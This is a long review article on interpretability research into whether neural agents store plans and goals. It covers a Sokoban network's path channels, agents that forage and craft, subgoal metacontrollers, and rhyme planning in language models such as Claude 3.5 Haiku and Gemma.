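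An invented level shows how these updates produce a route. The agent must push a box from A to the target at G, and has room around the edges to stand wherever it needs to.

| A (box) | B | C (wall) |
|---|---|---|
| D | wall | wall |
| E | F | G (target) |

The table below gives made-up values. "A right" is the value at square A in the channel for pushing a box right.

| Update | A right | B right | C right | A down | D down | E right | F right |
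|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first update, the weights that read the board start short path segments at both the box and the target. The box at A could go right or down, and a box at F would reach the target if the agent pushed it right.

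In the second, *plan extension kernels* lengthen the segments. A kernel is a small block of weights that the network applies at every square. Some kernels extend a segment forwards, from A to B and from A to D, and others extend it backwards, from F to E. The kernels for going straight are much stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to continue in a straight line until something stops it.

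The upper route reaches the wall at C in the third update. At a wall, $o$ is strongly negative, so the positive signal from B produces a negative value. By this update, the two halves of the lower route have met at the corner.

The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones, so over the next two updates the failure at C spreads back to B and then to A, where "right" is no longer the strongest direction. Channels for different directions also inhibit each other on the same square, a mechanism the researchers call *winner-takes-all*. Once "down" is stronger at A, it pushes "right" to zero.

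At update 3, someone reading only square A would conclude that the plan was to move the box right. By update 6, the plan is to move it down, on the same board. The real network makes three rounds of updates on each step, so these six updates would take two steps, and the change would count as a revision of the plan.

### Breaking the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the account by interfering with each mechanism. In a 20-by-20 level, they forced the values at a wall to be positive. The network no longer backed out of the dead end, and its plan went straight through the wall.

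They repeated this in 512 other levels, wherever a plan's value at a square had fallen by more than half in one step and a neighbouring square's value was negative. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but only 48.9% for those that hold imminent ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative values, including the competition between directions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by excluding those cases.

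To test the winner-takes-all mechanism, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route gained a slight advantage and eliminated the other within a couple of steps. When they set the weights between the channels for the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

The researchers also looked for the same structure in four networks trained from different random starting weights. They used an automatic labelling method, which agreed only moderately with their own labels for the box and agent channels in the first network (F1 score of 73.7%). All four networks had channels for near and distant moves and the same kind of extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The researchers tested what the network remembers only in the original network. FAR AI, the research organisation where the work was done, has released all five networks in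 its *learned-planner* collection.

### Erasing what the channels carried over

A network that started over from the board at each step could also do everything in the small example. To test whether this one does, the researchers removed the older contents of chosen channels and left the board visible.

They replaced each channel's stored values with those the network would have produced from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank hidden state. The channels could still hold one step of computation, but nothing from earlier steps. This is milder than setting the values to zero, and it uses values the network could have produced itself.

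| Channels affected | Relative drop in solve rate (%) | Levels still solved (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 | 32 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3 | 45 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5 | 69 |

The drops are percentages of the original network's performance, not percentage points. The last column applies them to the network's usual solve rate of 76.6% on medium-difficulty levels. A 57.6% drop therefore leaves it solving about 32% of these levels, whereas a drop of 57.6 percentage points would leave it solving 19%.

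This is the strongest evidence so far that a plan persists. The whole board was visible at every step, yet the network lost more than half its successes when its 37 path channels held nothing older than one step. Erasing 37 other channels did much less harm, so the number of channels doesn't explain the effect. This comparison is also some evidence against the possibility that the network fails simply because some channels contain fresh values and others contain old ones, since erasing the other 37 creates a similar mismatch.

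The test doesn't show whether the network lost a finished plan or one it was still building. Either would count as persistence, but the difference matters to someone trying to correct the agent. Researchers could distinguish the two by erasing the channels once, late in an episode, and timing the recovery. The 32% solve rate also doesn't measure what an agent can do without memory. The memoryless ResNet solves 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, presumably because training forced it to do all its planning in one step.

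A smaller experiment shows the network using a plan that it didn't make. The researchers built a level with two routes to the target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and wrote most of both into the starting hidden state. When each route was two squares short of the target, the network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. The board was the same both times, so the difference must have come from what the researchers had stored. They stored it only once, so recomputation can't explain its lasting effect, although this evidence comes from a single level.

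The other half of the network's hidden state, the *cell state*, is designed to preserve information over time, but the network makes little use of it to store its plan. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step reduced the solve rate by only 21%. Doing the same to the half that contains the path channels left the network unable to solve any level. The plan therefore persists mostly because each update rebuilds it from its previous version and the board.

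### Two moves through the same square

One box might have to move rightward through a square now, and another downward through the same square twenty steps later. The probes described earlier give only the next direction for each square. The network can hold both moves because it has separate *short-term* channels, for moves up to about ten steps away, and *long-term* channels, for moves about ten to fifty steps away. The names refer to how far off the move is, not how long a channel has held it.

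Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the activations over many such squares. Before the first box passed, "down" was active in the long-term channels but not the short-term ones. After the agent had pushed the first box right, "down" became active in the short-term channels too.

The weights explain the delay. The long-term "down" channel sends a signal to the short-term "down" channel throughout, but the short-term "right" channel blocks it. When the agent makes the push, the new observation shows the box in a different place, and the weights that process the observation cancel the completed "right" move, which unblocks the signal. Long-term channels don't take part in the winner-takes-all competition, so they can store a later move without interfering with the next one.

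Before the first push, the network already stores the move "down", but outside the short-term channels. Just after the push, "down" replaces "right" in those channels, because "right" is no longer needed. A probe trained only on the short-term channels would therefore find no trace of "down" before the push and predict it with high confidence just after, which would make it look as though the agent had only just chosen the move.

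The averages don't prove that the long-term channels stored the move from step to step, since the network could have recomputed it each time. The erasure test makes recomputation unlikely for the path channels as a group, but it didn't isolate the long-term channels.

### Plans that fade and plans that stick

The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards. With a small change to its output, it can play on larger ones, and it solves the 20-by-20 level with the dead end. It fails on the 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions of that level because the values weaken as the route grows, and the plan fades out after 10 to 15 squares.

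The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The values then travelled further, and the network solved the 40-by-40 level. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, whereas before it had failed on those larger than 15 by 15.

With a factor of 1.4, the plan in the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop. The network could no longer back out of a wrong route, and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. So the weights must be strong enough to sustain a good plan until it is complete, but weak enough to let the network abandon a bad one. Training seems to have found a balance that works for ten-by-ten boards.

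### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They compared the Sokoban agent's planning to a search from both ends, and they took the fact that it dropped some routes as evidence that it evaluates its plans.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a narrower definition of search, which required the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate the predicted outcome of each, and select the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

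They had looked for these values by training probes to predict the network's estimate of future reward. Probes that read the whole board predicted it almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent still had to cross. Probes that read one square at a time were less accurate, and the researchers saw no sign of separate values for separate plans. They also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm, and found that the number of thinking steps the network needed for a level was only weakly related to the number of positions A\* examined.

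Part of the disagreement came from missing evidence. In 2024, the researchers had found no evidence that the network held several plans at once, and no mechanism for choosing between them. The later study found both in the same network. Bush and colleagues had trained a different network, on about an eighth as many steps and with a different encoding of the board, so their pictures alone couldn't have settled the question for this network.

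The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the path channels' values to a *value function*, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation. Targets raise the values along a route, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the direction with the highest value. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition if detecting that a route hits a wall counts as predicting a consequence.

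The 2024 definition is harder to satisfy. The values don't measure expected reward, because they leave out the penalty for each step. The network usually picks short routes only because they connect first, which is why it could be made to choose a 13-square route over a 7-square one. Some of the weights also favour "down" over "right" for no good reason. The competition takes place separately on each square, so the network never has to compare complete plans. The 2024 researchers could still say they were right that the network doesn't assign a value to each plan. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the later team claim only "sort of a value function".

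### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also make the bolder claim that their network settles the question of whether *mesa-optimizers* exist. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself optimises for some goal, which matters for safety because that goal could be misgeneralized.

But FAR AI called the network a mesa-optimizer before anyone had found the mechanism. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the 2024 post that announced the network, based the label on the network's behaviour, while Taufeeque and colleagues doubted in their paper that it searched. The post left finding where networks evaluate plans to future work, so the label can't have depended on the kind of evidence that the weights later provided.

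*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR AI project, describes a network that blocks off dead ends until only the path between two points is left. The post calls even this network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. The Sokoban network is much more capable, because it has to choose between routes and order its moves. But it too can only connect boxes to targets, and nobody has shown that its goal is separate from the procedure that connects them.

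On a broad definition, then, the claim is reasonable. It would be stronger if the researchers could explain more of what the network does. They don't know what determines when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. They identify only one difference between the network's internal values and its training reward, the missing step penalty, and they consider it harmless.

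This network also doesn't have to store its goal, because the targets are on the board at every step. The channels that mark them are among the 37 whose older contents it could lose with little effect. The network appears to store its route but read the target locations from the board again at each step.

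## Looking for goals in agents that must remember

The Sokoban network can reread its targets from the board, but an agent that sees only a small part of its world has to remember some of what it needs. If it walks straight back to a lake it left 500 steps ago, it must have kept some information about where the lake was, because it couldn't have worked that out from the squares around it. Memory also matters when an agent pursues a series of subgoals that the input never names. For example, an agent that must visit coloured squares in a set order may see every square and still need its history to determine which comes next.

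The information that persists need not be a goal, though. The agent might remember only where the lake is, and decide again at each step, based on its thirst and that memory, to go there.

### A belief that changes while the goal stays fixed

According to *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), a recurrent agent's hidden state is usually thought to track a *belief*, an estimate of the parts of the world the agent can't see. The paper proposes another interpretation, that the hidden state tracks how small changes in the situation would affect later costs, which would be closer to a goal. But on a task of keeping a system stable, most hidden states trained on reward alone held no more of this information than a linear decoder could get from the situation itself.

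*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) shows how a robot's belief can change over an episode. At every step, the robot receives the coordinates of its destination, measured from its starting point, so it doesn't have to remember them, but it does have to keep track of its own position. When the researchers altered how the simulated robot responded to commands, or added noise to its estimate of its own movement, it reached fewer destinations. They infer that the network predicts its next position from its commands and then corrects the prediction with its sensors, much as a *Kalman filter* does in engineering. If the prediction is 30 centimetres of movement and the sensors indicate 20, the corrected estimate falls between the two. The output of a probe for the direction of the destination would therefore change at nearly every step,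 although the destination never moved.

### Foraging beyond the field of view

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a modified version of Craftax, which is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The world is 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees a 9-by-11 window, about 1% of it. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Its food is cows, which are found in patches that run out and slowly refill, so it must move between several patches to survive. The reward depends only on how many of four levels (health, food, drink and energy) are above half. Neither the reward nor the input specifies a destination.

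The researchers trained a recurrent network with 512 hidden units for three billion steps. Each episode takes place in a new arena, so the agent can't have learned the locations of food during training. It begins by walking in widening loops from its starting point and back, each covering a new direction. Later it mostly walks directly between patches it has found, though it still explores a little. Agents without a hidden state got stuck in small loops and survived much less time.

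To find out how the agents choose a patch, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, and they slightly avoided those where they had met predators. These preferences explain only a small part of the choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.12, where 0 means no explanatory power). The researchers also treated each choice as made 50 steps before the agent ate, but the agent may have chosen much earlier, or only when it came across the patch.

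They then trained linear decoders to read positions from the hidden state $h_t$. A separate decoder for each interval $\Delta t$ estimated where the agent had been that many steps earlier, or would be that many steps later:

$$\hat{p}_{t+\Delta t} = A h_t + b$$

The decoders recovered positions measured from the starting point more accurately than a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement, up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future. They did no better than chance on positions measured relative to the agent's own body.

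Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article of the same title for Harvard's Kempner Institute, call the decoding of future positions a strong indicator of planning. They also write that the agent plans its return visits up to hundreds of steps ahead, which is further than the decoders reached. Even within the decoders' range, the result may have another explanation. An agent's position 50 steps from now depends heavily on where it is and how it usually moves. If it is near the eastern edge of the arena, it will probably be further west later, whatever it plans to do. A decoder could use such patterns to predict future positions from the agent's current position alone. A stricter test would compare the decoder with a baseline given the agent's true recent path, to see whether the hidden state adds anything.

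The researchers had also trained the network to output its current position, measured as its distance from the starting point in each direction. When they removed this requirement, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions. The agent did worse in large arenas, but its patterns of movement hardly changed. It may have stored locations in a form that a linear decoder misses, or found its way by some other means.

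The agent's behaviour changes from exploring to revisiting, but the researchers did not decode the two phases separately. They trained each decoder on the first 75% of an episode and tested it on the rest, when the agent would mostly have been revisiting. This indirectly suggests that the code for position stayed roughly the same while the behaviour changed. It is not known whether a destination becomes easier to decode once the agent knows where the food is. It is also not known whether the agent uses the decoded positions, because the researchers never edited them.

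### Searching a Craftax agent for its goals

*Searching for Goals* describes how Bush, who led the study that decoded the Sokoban agent's plan, looked for goals in an agent that plays the original Craftax. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights that reads a buffer of past observations. It earns rewards for achievements, many of which have prerequisites. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. An agent in such a game might well keep track of its current subgoal.

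The first approach was to find that subgoal in the activations and change it. Bush's team trained linear probes to predict four things:

- the next achievement the agent would complete,
- the next item it would gather,
- the next item it would craft, and
- the next square in view that it would interact with.

The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that read only the raw observation. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it take up the new goals.

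Bush concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The failed steering is better evidence for this than the probe comparison. If the next goal can be worked out from what is on the screen, a probe on the activations can't do much better than a probe on the observation, whether or not the network represents the goal. In the maze network, the cheese is visible in the image, so the channels that mark it would probably have failed the same comparison, yet editing them redirected the mouse.

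The steering could have failed even if the agent had a goal. The probes' labels record what the agent did next, which may have been incidental to its goal. An agent heading for iron might gather wood as it passes a tree, and the label would then be "wood". The agent might also keep its goal in the activations of an earlier observation, where attention can retrieve it, and editing the newest activations would leave that goal unchanged. Or the probes' directions may correlate with the goal without influencing the agent.

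Averages can also hide a memory that the agent seldom needs. If the next action is obvious on most steps, the probes and the baseline will score about the same overall, even if the agent relies on a stored subgoal for the few other steps. The team could check for this by comparing steps where the agent sees the same observation after different histories, as in ForkWorld.

The simplest explanation is still that the agent stores no goal because it doesn't need one. ForageWorld's designers say their changes made the game depend more on memory than the original Craftax did, which fits this explanation.

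The second approach changed the agent's weights. The team trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a single new reward, such as for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values. The team then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make it do as well as the retrained copy. When the team copied in the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

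The transplant changed what the agent did, but it didn't uncover a goal that researchers could redirect at will. Each set of weights works only for the reward that produced it. Bush suspects that the transplant strengthens reflexes, so that the agent attacks when it sees a cow, and finds no sign of long-term planning towards a new goal. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a lot, as one would expect if they adjust the same skills.

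The transplant also doesn't show whether a goal persists within an episode. The new weights are the same at every step, so even an agent with no memory would attack cows at both step 1 and step 500.

### Inferring a subgoal that the input never names

In Craftax, the agent's next aim was often obvious from the screen. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks in which the next aim isn't obvious. In the first, an expert agent visits coloured squares in a set order on a 7-by-7 grid with eight such squares. Each subgoal is a particular pair of colours visited in order, and each training task is a sequence of three subgoals. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to walk to coloured areas by controlling its eight joints, and each colour is a subgoal.

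The researchers recorded the experts, then trained networks to predict the next action from the recording so far. They used a transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels, so a network could infer a subgoal only from the expert's movements. If the first few moves lead towards both red and green, either could be the target until the expert turns away from one of them.

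Linear probes could partly decode the current subgoal from the transformer. Within a single decision, their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Over the steps of an episode, the probes gave increasing probability to the correct subgoal as evidence accumulated. The early steps lower the 50% average because the first moves often fit several subgoals.

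Probes on the last layer did worse for networks trained for more than 100,000 updates, perhaps because that layer had come to deal mainly with the next action. But longer training tended to make the subgoals easier to control.

To control them, the researchers trained a matrix $U$ for each subgoal and used it to change the residual stream $e$ at one layer, on every step:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

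Applying the matrices in the right order got the network to complete new tasks, including grid tasks with six subgoals instead of three. This worked best near the middle of the network, even though probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. After those layers, there may be too few left to turn a subgoal into an action.

No single observation contains the subgoal, so the network must use information from earlier steps. But a transformer can infer the subgoal again at every step from the whole recording, so the probe scores don't show that it kept an earlier conclusion. The probes also read the network's belief about a goal, which during training is the expert's goal. When the network's own predictions control the agent, the network is in effect inferring what it is doing from its own recent actions.

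### Deciding when to switch

In these tests, the researchers chose each subgoal and the moment to change it. They then trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to do both without labels. It holds a code $z_t$ for the current subgoal and updates it on every step:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

Here $\tilde{z}_t$ is a proposed new code, and the *switching gate* $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to adopt. The metacontroller turns $z_t$ into a matrix that steers the main network, as before. Suppose one number in the code is 0.8 and the proposed value is −0.5. With a gate of 0.01, the new value is 0.787, and the subgoal hardly changes. With a gate of 0.99, it is −0.487, and the new subgoal almost entirely replaces the old one.

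The metacontroller computes the gate from the main network's current activations, a summary of earlier ones and the current code. The metacontroller needs no information about the future to do this, so it can also decide when to switch while the agent is acting. During training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole recording, which helps it identify subgoals that become clear only from later moves. Training penalises the amount of information in the proposals but doesn't directly penalise switching.

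After training, the gate stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert's true subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match as essentially perfect and illustrate it with three episodes from each environment. The match held over a range of penalty strengths, as long as the main network's weights stayed fixed. When the researchers trained the two networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very start. This suggests that the main network had already learned activity that changes at subgoal boundaries, and that joint training prevented or disrupted it.

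The researchers also forced switches partway along a route. At step 30, they inserted a code for a chosen colour, taken from a run with a different layout. The ant then reached that colour in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the code. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes influence where the ant goes, but most forced switches failed.

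Holding a code for many steps also made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers replaced the part that proposes codes with a policy trained with a reward given only for completing a whole sequence. The system learned tasks that the main network, acting alone, had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing. A version that had to adopt a new code on every step never learned them.

The code persists because the researchers wrote the equation that carries it forward, and it sits outside the main network. Their results show that the main network can follow a subgoal stored elsewhere. The probes don't show whether the network would maintain a subgoal by itself.

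### If the memory were erased

These agents would probably react quite differently from one another if researchers erased their memory halfway through an episode but kept the current observation. The foraging agent would lose the locations of its patches and might start its exploratory loops again. The Craftax agent with transplanted weights would still attack any cow it saw, because its weights make it tend to do so at every step. If the metacontroller lost its code, the agent would lose its current subgoal even with every coloured square in view. The main network might infer a subgoal again if it kept the record of earlier moves.

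Erasing memory gave the best evidence of a stored plan in Sokoban. Janny and colleagues also cleared their robot's hidden state every three seconds, and its success rate fell from 100% to 75%. They report that it forgot which parts of the building it had explored and got stuck. But the robot still received its destination on every step, so the drop doesn't show that it had stored a goal. The other studies don't include this test, though it would suit the foraging agent. Researchers could wait until the agent sets off for a distant patch, then replace its hidden state with one from a run in which it had found the same patches but was heading for a different one. If it changed course, the hidden state would contain a destination as well as a map. If it carried on, it was probably choosing its destination again at each step from its remembered locations and its current hunger and thirst.

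## Looking for planned words inside language models

When a language model writes a poem, each token can count as a step and the whole poem as one episode, because the model's only actions are the words it writes. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word many tokens earlier, and the rest of the second line should lead up to that last word.

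### Preparation or coincidence

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much the activations at a single token reveal about later tokens. They had GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, read "Madison Square Garden is located in". They then copied one layer's activations at "in" to the last token of an unrelated prompt. If the model went on to write "New York City", those activations must have carried the phrase. The method worked best when they trained the receiving prompt to bring out such information, predicting later tokens with up to about 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for guessing each token from the one before it.

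This doesn't require much foresight because the researchers filled in the intermediate tokens. The model had to predict "York" with "New" already in place. Accuracy was 95% where the model was most confident about its next token but only 26% where it was least confident, which suggests that many of the successes were stock phrases.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible reasons why activations predict later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useless for the current token but helps with later ones. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, what the model computes for the current token also happens to help with later ones. To predict "New", for example, the model must work out that the answer is New York, and it can reuse that result for later tokens.

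Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because the error at each token depends partly on what the model computed at earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the error at token $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at token $i$. The terms with $j > i$ reward computation that pays off later. Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* models without these terms. A myopic model can still read the activations of earlier tokens, but its training never rewards it for preparing them.

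The first experiment used a made-up task that requires preparing for later outputs. At each position, the model received a random number $x_n$ and a switch. The switch determined whether it had to output $x_n$ or the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help with the output there, but it reduces the computation needed later. Ordinary models learned to do this, and their error was between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic models had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, hardly better than always answering zero.

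Ordinary text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier activations had an error of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier activations, even though it didn't reward the model for preparing them. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in a series of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, so larger models may do more pre-caching.

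*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. It examines *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that each tend to represent one concept. In the language model Gemma 2, the features that resulted most from pre-caching were less useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead than the features that directly helped predict the next token. But this result is an average over ordinary text, where the next few words often share a topic. In a couplet, the sound of a line's final word does little to help predict the line's first word, so breadcrumbs are a less likely explanation there.

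In both accounts, information persists because the model uses activations from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The accounts differ on why those activations are useful, and a breadcrumb doesn't have to encode any particular later word.

### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead small models plan on different tasks. They compressed a model's activations over the whole prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the final activations that produced each token it then wrote. They then measured the *mutual information* between the prompt's code and each token's code, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

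On an artificial language with strict grammar rules, the prompt's code was most informative about the next token. Its mutual information with the token ten places after that was about a fifth as high. The pattern differed on a path-finding task, in which the prompt listed the links between numbered points in random order and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. When the path had two intermediate points, the prompt's code was more informative about the second of these than the first. The model may have worked backwards from the destination, or the second intermediate point may simply be easier to determine. On paths with four intermediate points, the mutual information stayed high throughout.

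The researchers also looked for signs that the models considered alternatives. Each problem had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When a model wrote one correct path, the prompt's code contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. For the longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model solved 60% of the problems. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had a ratio of 1.82 and solved 85% of them.

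So how far ahead these models plan depends on what the task requires. But the researchers changed nothing inside the models, so the results, like a probe score, don't show that the models used the information.

### Rabbit, habit and green

The best-known causal evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

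When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit" instead. The wording before the final word also changed, because the "rabbit" features had promoted "like" by activating features for comparisons. Without them, the model used a transition that suited "habit".

The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model originally ended the second line with "the peaceful night". When they added features for "green" at the newline, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the examples they present as a success ends in "hare", so the features may encode the animal rather than the exact word.

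The suppression experiment is better evidence that the model normally plans this way, because it removes something the model had produced itself. Injecting "green" shows that the model can build a line towards a given word, but an artificially strong signal may have more influence than a natural one. Most of the evidence comes from a few examples in a single model whose weights are not public.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a specific later word and suppressing it

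- changed the very next token,
- changed at least one token between that one and the later word, and
- removed the later word from the text.

No feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues call this *improvisation*.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Eight tokens before it wrote the "1", a feature for "1" was already influencing its choice of a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, they classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They could not clearly label the other 36, in some cases because the later token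 was already in the prompt or because suppression produced nonsense.

An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one of its failures, it had features for both the correct next part of a formula and an incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the incorrect one, the model wrote the right formula. The ability to plan may therefore exist before instruction training, and that training may then help the model settle on the right plan.

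### Changing the rhyme in open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which a model represents a later word or rhyme in advance, from *backward planning*, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it.

To test forward planning, the researchers averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines that ended in one sound, such as "-ing", and over 85 that ended in another, such as "-ight". They multiplied the difference between the averages by 1.5 and added the result to the model's activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the edit, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the edit produced the new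 rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without it.

To test backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. This left only the rest of the second line as a clue to the rhyme. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme predicted that rhyme about as well, so the subject of the first line can't be the whole explanation.

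The researchers found a similar effect when models answered questions. In all 23 models, steering from "heart" towards "eye" also made the model more likely to write "an" before the noun.

One small experiment tested the simpler explanation that steering changes only the intermediate word and the rest follows from it. Gemma3 27B had to complete "Now there" after a prompt saying that there had been seven keys and four were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead typed in "is" themselves, the model never wrote "1". The edit must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb. However, this was the researchers' example prompt, and steering changed the number much less often across the whole dataset.

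Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They call something a plan only if it involves both forward and backward planning. In one of their tasks, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct only because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and boosting them in examples the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely.

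Small models could often work out the later word without using it to choose the earlier one. In a counting task, they produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog", in which the number is correct but the verb doesn't agree with it.

Couplets were harder, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. The edit also changed the words in the middle of the second line, but those words did not suit the new rhyme any better. Under steering, the model was as likely to end the original line with the new rhyme as it was to end the line written under steering that way.

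Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over short distances. In a few couplets, the model used a feature for a specific word, such as "night", before writing that word. Boosting such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a whole phrase, such as "in the night". In the largest model, about 10% of the steered stories were coherent and contained the word, with the preceding words adapted to fit it.

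### A rhyme stored in one place

*Where's the Plan?* examines which tokens hold the information about the rhyme in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme word well from the activations at the last word of the first line and at the newline, but much less well from those at the first words of the second line. In Gemma-3-27B, accuracy dropped by as much as 38 percentage points from the newline to the next token.

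A token near the end of the line can use attention to look up the rhyme where the model first stored it, so the tokens in between need not carry it. If they don't, probe accuracy would fall across those tokens, as though the model had formed a plan and then lost it.

The researchers tested which tokens affect the rhyme by using pairs of prompts whose opening lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on one prompt but replaced all the activations at a single token with those from the other. The table shows how often the next line then rhymed with the other prompt's word.

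| Model | Replaced at last word (%) | Replaced at newline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Replacing the activations at any one of the tested tokens in the second line had no effect. The weak probe scores there are therefore not evidence that the model lost the rhyme, because the rhyme wasn't stored at those tokens. But the researchers changed only one token at a time, so they could have missed information stored jointly across several tokens.

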